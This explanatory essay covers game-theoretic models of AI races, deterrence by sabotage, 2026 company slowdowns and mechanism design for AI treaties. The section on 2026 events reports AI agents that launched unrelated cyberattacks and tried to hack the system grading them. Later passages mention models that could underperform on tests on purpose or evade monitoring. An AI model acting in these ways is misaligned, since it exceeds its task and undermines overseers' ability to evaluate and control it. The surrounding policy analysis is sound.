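Companies and states competing to build advanced AI may accept some risk of disaster to finish first, much as two governments in a nuclear crisis may each accept some risk of war to win a dispute. Careful testing takes time and computing power that competitors could otherwise use to develop AI faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this race, in which the winner's level of safety determines the outcome for everyone.

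### Trading safety for speed

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is higher, capability matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety.

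Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s · e. But the team wins one race in n anyway, and in those races its AI is now more likely to fail. In the Nash equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

s · e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e · n)

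If the result is above 1, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, s is exactly 1 and there is no risk.

Suppose the same two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, which would give it a nearly 20 percent chance of success instead of certain defeat. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety to 0.3, because the rival would then have to give up safety entirely to catch up. The chance of disaster is therefore 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

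In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x / (e · n − e + 1), again capped at 1. Only weak teams then take large risks. The table gives the average chance of disaster in all three cases.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
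| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (μ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams or increasing the importance of skill never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

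Surprisingly, teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. In the first row, teams that know nothing are already fully safe, so learning that one of them is far ahead can't make them safer, while learning that they are close makes the leader cut safety. However, sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent if all capabilities are known and 56 percent if each team knows only its own.

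This does not necessarily contradict Baliga and Sjöström's finding that talks can prevent an arms race, because the governments in their model learn whether a rival wants to race, while these teams learn how close a rival is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

Their results depend on several strong assumptions. They assume that the first AI ends the race, so the losers' systems can do no harm. If losing teams could also cause a disaster, a winner's caution would not prevent one caused by a careless team that finished second. They also assume that safety work always slows a team down and has no benefit besides reducing risk, and that teams choose their level of safety once, know the exact risk, and cannot make binding agreements.

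### How much a small lead is worth

In this model, the team with the highest score wins even if its lead is tiny. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states developing a dangerous military technology and vary how decisive a small lead is. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little extra speed greatly raises a state's chance of winning.

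They find that revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. The first effect is usually stronger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies best when the winner takes all. If second place is still worth having, inspections that reveal each side's progress may reduce the danger.

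A state that is behind may also choose to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker one uses a risky technology only after it catches up. This restraint is less reliable between bitter enemies.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, would not frighten everyone into waiting, because the loser of the race suffers the catastrophe too. Tan's model was first circulated in December 2025.

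Two players can each deploy an AI system worth V. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is not safe, each player loses D. The first to deploy pays a cost I and leaves its rival a share S of the benefits. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

Follower: S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Suppose V is 100, π is 80 percent, I is 10, S is zero and D is 1,000. The leader expects −130 and the follower −200. If D were 10,000, they would expect −1,930 and −2,000, so leading is better by 70 in both cases.

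With D at 1,000, leading is better than following when V is above 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only when V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy systems that they expect to make them worse off. A larger catastrophe widens the region. With D at 10,000, its upper end rises to about 2,500. Nuclear deterrence differs because a government that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so D counts only against attacking.

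Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, although at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. Leading is then worth an extra 5 percent of D, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This raises the advantage of leading from 70 to 120 when D is 1,000, and to 570 when D is 10,000.

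The weak point in Tan's argument is that it leaves out the case where neither side deploys. Tan compares leading with following, which makes sense only if the rival will deploy anyway. If both hold back, each gets 0. The table adds this case to the example with D at 1,000 and assumes that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. It lists A's result first.

| | B deploys | B waits |
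|---|---|---|
| **A deploys** | −165, −165 | −130, −200 |
| **A waits** | −200, −130 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game, and A should deploy only if it thinks B is more than 79 percent likely to deploy. If D were 10,000, the threshold would be 98 percent, so a larger catastrophe does favour restraint when each player is unsure what the other will do. Similarly, in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, cooperation is stable if the expected cost of unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

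Tan replies that the RAND model describes players before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That assumption may accurately describe present attitudes, but they can change. The cancellation shows that fear alone is not enough to stop someone convinced that a rival will go ahead, but it does not show that this conviction is justified.

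Sharing the benefits would also weaken the incentive to race. In the example, leading stops being better than following once the follower is guaranteed about 44 percent of the benefits. Tan proposes making the leader liable for 2D, though that would exceed any company's assets.

### Deterring a rival's bid for dominance

States might deter one another from racing to build advanced AI by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that if one state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that each state would hold back because it expected this. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, then attack power supplies or data centres if those failed.

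In Tan's terms, the threat adds a loss that only the leader bears, so it does not cancel out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this balance already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They suggest that states make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and accepting some inspection.

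Whether a state would carry out the threat depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. Suppose the state would lose 500 if its rival became dominant and 50 if it attempted sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. If sabotage succeeds half the time, it is worthwhile against any project with more than a 20 percent chance of success. If the rival spreads its computing over many protected sites, so that sabotage succeeds only 10 percent of the time, it is not worthwhile even against a project that is certain to succeed.

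Critics doubt that the conditions for deterrence hold. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions whether sabotage would be reliable and could stay limited. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states would struggle to see how close a rival is to superintelligence. A state might miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed no new data centre, or attack a project that posed no threat. *Refining MAIM* (David Abecassis, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that states need a clear red line well before AI becomes dangerous, because progress could be too fast for them to react later.

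Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence has also worked without perfect information or precise red lines. This is a fair point about uncertainty, but the comparison has a more serious problem. A state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, so any doubt pushes it to act early, whereas a state with a secure second strike can wait. This is closer to Schelling's armed householder and burglar than to a standoff between missile submarines. Minor sabotage is, however, a much more believable threat than nuclear war and might give states time to negotiate, though it would do nothing about a race between companies in the same country.

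### Delays and withheld releases in 2026

Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had such a warning in the summer of 2026, when a group of its AI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

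Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for the slowdown, early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring added about 20 percent to the company's use of computing power, a rare measure of how much safety work can slow development.

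The slowdown had limits. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing some training may therefore have cost it less than usual, since it could use the freed capacity to serve customers.

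At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so the decision delayed the company by weeks but did not lose it its place in the race.

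Anthropic then delayed a model without having had an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. One commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used the time for later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

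### What one company's restraint can achieve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group says its model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The delay stops pretraining but not the company's other research, so the January model can use better methods than a November one would have.

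Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the policy lasted throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

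These figures come from a model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days is very uncertain. They also measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives, which leaves out any change in how safe it is. Better protection against theft could reduce risk by more than a three-day delay suggests if it kept a model away from a less careful developer.

Armstrong and colleagues' model helps show when restraint by one party works. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If one team switches to full safety and the other does not change, the careful team wins only one race in eight, so the risk falls only to 44 percent.

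The result is very different if the rival sees the change and believes it. The rival can then win without taking such large risks, so its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls to 12 percent. The careful team wins a third of the races, and its average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Unilateral restraint can therefore be worthwhile, but only if the rival trusts it and is not already cutting safety for fear of somebody else. This is a good argument for Anthropic's agreement to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

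When rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader's head start limits how much time it can spend on safety. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the September essay, he hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment, which is longer than one company's usual lead. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and concludes that the United States cannot get them without an agreement with China.

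Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended this position with a hypothetical example. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and 60 percent when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This is Tan's saviour premium, and the argument depends on whether the company is right to think that AI would go better in its hands.

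### How competition can reward safety

The race models leave out commercial rewards for safety. Amodei accepts that competition can drive standards down but argues that it can also cause a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

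Even a modest reward for safety could greatly reduce the risk. In the two-team example with a 50 percent risk, suppose a fully safe team earns customers and goodwill worth a quarter of the prize, whether or not it wins, and a less safe team earns proportionally less. Both teams then raise their safety from 0.5 to 0.75, which halves the risk. If the reward were worth half the prize, they would choose full safety.

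There is still little evidence for such rewards. Amodei's account of recruitment comes from a company that benefits from being known for safety, and it includes no figures. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company gave up a finished product. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and customers can notice this fault. They can't observe whether a system has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, so they can hardly pay more for the safer one. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledge a competitive disadvantage from slowing down, which suggests that the rewards do not yet make up for it.

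Governments can add to the reward by making unsafe releases harder. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving each customer's access (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Such pressure makes speed less valuable to a company whose model officials would not approve. It works less well on risks that arise before release, since a company can use a powerful model for its own research without selling it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. If rivals agreed to them, these limits would also cover models inside companies.

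## Designing rules that rivals will accept and keep

Shared limits on AI would remove much of the pressure on companies to race, but each company has to accept the limits and keep to them. Mechanism design is the study of which rules lead self-interested parties with private information to a desired outcome. Its theorems identify some agreements that good drafting can achieve and others that need outside money or force.

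### Private information and willing participants

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a set of messages that parties can send and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. An auction is a mechanism, and so is a conference where countries announce pledges. The designer chooses the rule without knowing what each party stands to gain or lose. For example, only an AI company knows how capable its unreleased model is, and only a government knows what it would give up to be rid of a rival's missiles.

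A voluntary rule must leave no party worse off for joining (the participation constraint) and make telling the truth each party's best choice (incentive compatibility). *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes Hurwicz's finding that if truth-telling must be best whatever the others do, no rule in an ordinary economy can meet both conditions and still achieve all the possible gains.

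The revelation principle makes it possible to prove such a result without checking every conceivable rule. If the parties follow equilibrium strategies under some rule, each could instead report its private information to a mediator, who carries out that party's strategy for it. A party that gained by lying to the mediator could also have gained under the original rule by acting as if it had different information, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium. A truthful rule, under which the parties report honestly in equilibrium, can therefore match any result that a more complicated rule achieves. To prove that no treaty, auction or negotiation can reach an outcome, it is enough to show that no truthful rule can.

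The mediator is only a device for the proof. Governments seldom trust anyone with their military secrets, so real agreements may achieve less than the theory allows.

### Bargains that need outside money

Suppose a country owns weapons material worth x to it, and a neighbour would pay up to y to have it destroyed. Only the owner knows x and only the neighbour knows y, and each number is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. Both countries can gain from a deal whenever y is greater than x, but the owner has a reason to exaggerate x and the neighbour has a reason to understate y.

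The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) illustrates the same problem with the sale of a piano. The buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the best equilibrium, they trade only if the piano is worth more to the buyer by at least a quarter of the range of possible values, which would be $25 million for the weapons material. About 44 percent of worthwhile trades then fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still obtain 84 percent of the possible gains.

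Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no voluntary rule can capture all the gains from such a bargain without outside money, and calculated the smallest subsidy that would make this possible. In the example, the neighbour could pay x, the owner could receive y, and an outsider could cover the difference. Neither side's report would affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to lie. The subsidy would average $16.7 million per negotiation, as much as the owner and the neighbour's average combined gain. An outsider should therefore pay it only if the bargain also makes the outsider safer, which is plausible for material that thieves could turn into a bomb.

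The theorem applies when the parties are unsure whether a worthwhile bargain exists. If both knew that x was below $40 million and y above $60 million, a fixed price of $50 million would always suit them. The problem also shrinks in large markets. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* surveys results in which trade becomes nearly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but arms control usually has only two or three parties.

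Public goods raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a safeguard costs 90 and is worth 50, 40 and 20 to three countries. Under a rule that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in the early 1970s, the countries report their values and build the safeguard if the total exceeds the cost. Each then pays the cost minus what the others reported, which comes to 30, 20 and 0. Understating its value would not lower a country's fee and could lose it the safeguard, so honesty is its best choice whatever the others report. But the fees add up to only 50, so someone else has to pay the remaining 40.

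A later rule by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balances the budget, but some parties would refuse to join once they knew how much the project was worth to them. If everyone must consent, the chance of funding a public good can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows they could all be better off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may partly explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity. Agreements between states today also require every party's consent.

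### Promises that depend on other promises

Suppose three AI companies can each hold back a dangerous project. A company that holds back loses 10, and each of the three, including itself, gains 6.

| Companies holding back | Result for each that holds back | Result for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | – |

Each of the three companies gains 4 by going ahead, whatever the others do, so all three go ahead and get 0. Suppose instead that each can sign a binding contract not to go ahead, which takes effect only if all three sign. If both rivals sign, a company gets 8 by signing and 0 by refusing. If either rival refuses, the contract doesn't take effect, so signing makes no difference. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and no company has to trust the others before it signs.

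A conditional promise makes joining safe, but the contract must still be binding, because each company would gain 4 by breaking it once it takes effect. Requiring everyone to join also gives each party a veto. If 20 countries each had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing for domestic reasons, all 20 would sign only 36 percent of the time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. A threshold of 18 out of 20 would succeed 92 percent of the time, but a country that expected the other 19 to join could then stay out and free ride.

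Nobody signing is also a Nash equilibrium, because one signature alone changes nothing. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution called the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay each signer a bonus if too few sign. With a bonus of 1, a company in the example gets 8 by signing if the others sign and 1 if they don't, compared with 0 for refusing. Every company therefore signs, and the sponsor pays nothing. With the 20 hesitant countries and a rule of unanimity, however, the sponsor would pay about 12 bonuses on average. The bonus should also stay below 8, or a company that had signed would prefer the contract to fail.

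In laboratory experiments, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found that refund bonuses raised the success rate of crowdfunding campaigns by 50 percent or more, and that offering bonuses only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone. Participants could not break their pledges, so the experiments test only whether people join.

David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft suggested in 2015 that countries negotiate one carbon price on the principle "I will if you will". In its simplest form, each country proposes a price and the lowest proposal binds everyone. The same rule can apply to emissions cuts. In the earlier example of 20 identical countries, where each would cut 1 alone, a common cut of q would give each country a net benefit of 20q − q²/2, which is highest when q is 20. Every country would therefore propose 20, the ideal amount.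 If one country valued the climate half as much as the rest, it would propose 10, and the others would each receive 150 instead of 200. No country gains by misreporting its preferred cut, but the least willing participant sets the cut for everyone.

Klaus Schmidt and Ockenfels tested a common commitment in 2021 with players whose costs and benefits differed. When agreements were enforceable, negotiating one uniform commitment produced more cooperation than separate pledges or commitments tailored to each player. The simplicity of a uniform commitment seems to have helped more than tailoring did.

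Jobst Heitzig and colleagues proposed a more flexible rule in 2023, modelled partly on an American compact whose member states will award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once enough states join. Each country offers cuts that depend on what others do, and the largest set of cuts that satisfies every condition becomes binding. Suppose A and B each offer 10 if the others cut at least 15 in total, and C offers 8 if the others cut at least 20. All three conditions are met, so the total is 28. If C offered only 4, A and B would each get only 14 from the others and would withdraw, so C's condition would fail too. C therefore cannot do less without losing the cuts it wants from A and B. Countries can limit such a collapse by adding smaller offers with easier conditions.

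Heitzig and colleagues entered their rule in a competition that simulated climate negotiations between AI agents, but such simulations are weak evidence of how governments would behave. Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler had already tested a related rule on people, who could offer to contribute if enough others did. They contributed more than people did in a game with ordinary voluntary contributions. Reischmann and Oechssler's theory relies on players revising their offers from round to round until they find a good combination. Climate negotiators can do this because they meet every year, but governments deciding whether to restrain a fast-moving technology may have time for only one or two attempts.

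### How often to inspect

A party that has joined still has to expect that cheating will not pay. Let g be the gain from cheating without being caught, f the penalty if inspectors catch it, p the chance of an inspection and d the chance that an inspection finds the violation. Cheating has no expected gain if

p · d · f ≥ (1 − p · d) · g, so p ≥ g / (d · (g + f))

| Gain from cheating | Penalty | Chance that an inspection finds it | Chance of inspection needed |
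|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 56% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 58% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | No rate is enough |
| 100 | 90 | 50% | No rate is enough |

Inspectors have incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs them k, detects cheating with probability d, and a discovery is worth v to them. They will inspect only if the probability of cheating is at least k / (d · v). In the Nash equilibrium, the probability of cheating equals this threshold, which does not depend on the penalty. As the political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out in 1989, a heavier penalty then leads inspectors to inspect less often without reducing violations. A treaty can avoid this by committing inspectors to a minimum number of visits. New START instead set a maximum of 18 inspections a year.

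Inspecting a small random sample of missiles can deter large violations of warhead limits. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly loads extra warheads on 20 of them. Inspectors who open 18 missiles at random have a 61 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The chance rises to 86 percent if the country cheats on 40 missiles and falls to 4.5 percent if it cheats on one. Missing one overloaded missile matters little when each side has hundreds. It would matter much more if both sides had agreed to keep only ten, so deep cuts require better inspections than modest ones.

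Large computing clusters are hard to hide, but a single successful violation might be decisive, which makes g, the gain from cheating, very large. Inspectors also have to arrive before the AI training run ends. If a run takes 90 days and inspectors come at random times, they need about 6.5 visits a year to have an 80 percent chance of arriving during it. If better algorithms cut the run to 45 days, they need 13. Continuous monitoring makes more sense, and some proposals for an agreement led by the United States and China would track AI chips and verify how they are used.

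Regulators cannot tell what a company is doing just by monitoring its chips, because the same hardware can serve customers, test safety measures or train a more powerful model. A company can hide a capability project inside a safety programme more easily than a country can hide a warhead. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to sort these uses. They want a definition that slows progress when regulators restrict the activities it covers, still works when companies relabel their work, and is simple enough for experts to agree on. They would rather count some harmless work as dangerous than count dangerous work as harmless.

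### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

A limit on what AI systems can do, rather than on the computing they use, needs a measure of ability. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th correct token in a test of T tokens, then

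log-perplexity = −(1/T) · Σ ln pᵢ

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, so companies limit ability by agreeing not to go below a certain score. Pretraining loss is another name for a model's log-perplexity after pretraining.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores and accepted that this would help competitors see where the company stood. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would commit not to pass an agreed limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written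 reasoning for signs of trouble.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea eight days later and argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Without those details, nobody can calculate whether a company would gain by cheating.

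Scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their scores are 0.92 and 0.71, and a rule that stops models scoring below 0.75 would stop only the second. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would largely do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that differences in training data are harder to adjust for.

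On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, as Faisal (2026) reports them in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

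| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three Claude models with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. These examples come from a period when reinforcement learning drove most progress. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, so loss may track recent progress better. But a company that reached the limit could return to reinforcement learning.

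Kaplan expects this response and considers it dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore make models less safe at the same level of ability.

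Companies could also make their scores worse on purpose. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a new model would reach 0.69. The company might get 0.71 instead by training on slightly less text of the kind in the test, with almost no loss of useful ability. Kaplan thinks companies could evade the limit this way with almost no downside. In reply to a similar objection, Davidmanheim said that most other plausible measures are even easier to game, though he agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient.

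Besides loss, Kaplan would measure models' general ability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes further figures for evaluators to verify, including how each company divides its computing power.

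Kaplan's critics and supporters could both benefit from measuring general ability after training, because companies advertise these scores to customers and would lose sales by understating them. This makes honest reporting somewhat more attractive, as incentive compatibility requires. It does not help with models that a company keeps for its own research, where a low score would not reduce sales. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is one reason to measure whether it can evade monitoring.

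Some critics of perplexity prefer limits on computing power, which are easier to verify but weaken as algorithms improve. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

Each company knows which measure would restrict it first, so neither is a neutral judge. A good way to reduce this bias would be to agree on the measures and how to revise them before anyone knows which company will reach the limit.

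### Prizes and purchase guarantees

Rules can also offer prizes for good results. Prizes are attractive when a sponsor can recognise success but does not know who is likely to achieve it. A researcher with a 10 percent chance of winning $1 billion has reason to spend up to $100 million, and the sponsor pays only if somebody succeeds.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or is in short supply. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation offered $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a leading killer of young children. Manufacturers that agreed to sell doses in poor countries for no more than $3.50 received about $7 a dose for early supplies. By one estimate, the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives by 2020. Some of the vaccines were close to approval before the offer, so this is better evidence that guarantees expand production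 than that they lead to new research. In 2022, a group of technology companies and others promised to spend $925 million on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

The same method could pay for better masks or vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, both of which a buyer can test. The method suits AI safety less well, because nobody can yet write a test that only a safe superintelligent system would pass. A prize for passing an imperfect test would reward developers for training systems to pass it.

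### The windfall clause

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, would have AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with humanity. Suppose a company pledges 20 percent of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output (about $1.2 trillion). If it made $3 trillion in profit, it would owe $360 billion. If it now sees only a 1 percent chance of making that much, its expected payment for that year is $3.6 billion, so the promise is much cheaper to make now than once the profit is assured.

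A windfall clause would probably do little to slow a race. In Tan's example, being first was better for a rival than being second until its guaranteed share reached about 44 percent. A windfall clause would divide a smaller share than that among everyone in the world.

A company's promise to share its AI profits also has to hold after the company becomes rich. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent, but it replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it reorganised in 2025. A company that controlled the most valuable technology in history would have much more power to renegotiate than OpenAI had, and its government might take the money before it could be shared.

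### No higher authority and no second attempt

Companies can rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but states have to create their own penalties, for example by leaving deposits with a third party. In the three-company example, cheating gains 4, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, a deposit of 4 is enough to deter it. A nuclear power would need to deposit something worth more than a military advantage, and trust whoever held it. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Russia continued the war.

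Where nobody can hold a deposit, rivals can threaten to stop cooperating. A company in the example gains 4 once by cheating but then loses 8 in every later period if the others retaliate by going ahead themselves. Cooperation can last if the company values the next period at least a third as much as the present one. The threat doesn't work if cheating gives the company such a large lead that the others can no longer hurt it, or if cheating kills everyone.

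Nobody can be punished after extinction. A reward for survival could be paid, but it would be extremely expensive. For the $5 billion safety measure that lowers a company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the reward would have to be $1 trillion to make the measure worthwhile, and a company that skipped it would still collect the reward 99 percent of the time. Rules against extinction therefore have to reward or punish what inspectors can see beforehand, and the measures have to be roughly right the first time, whereas climate negotiators could replace the Kyoto Protocol when it failed.

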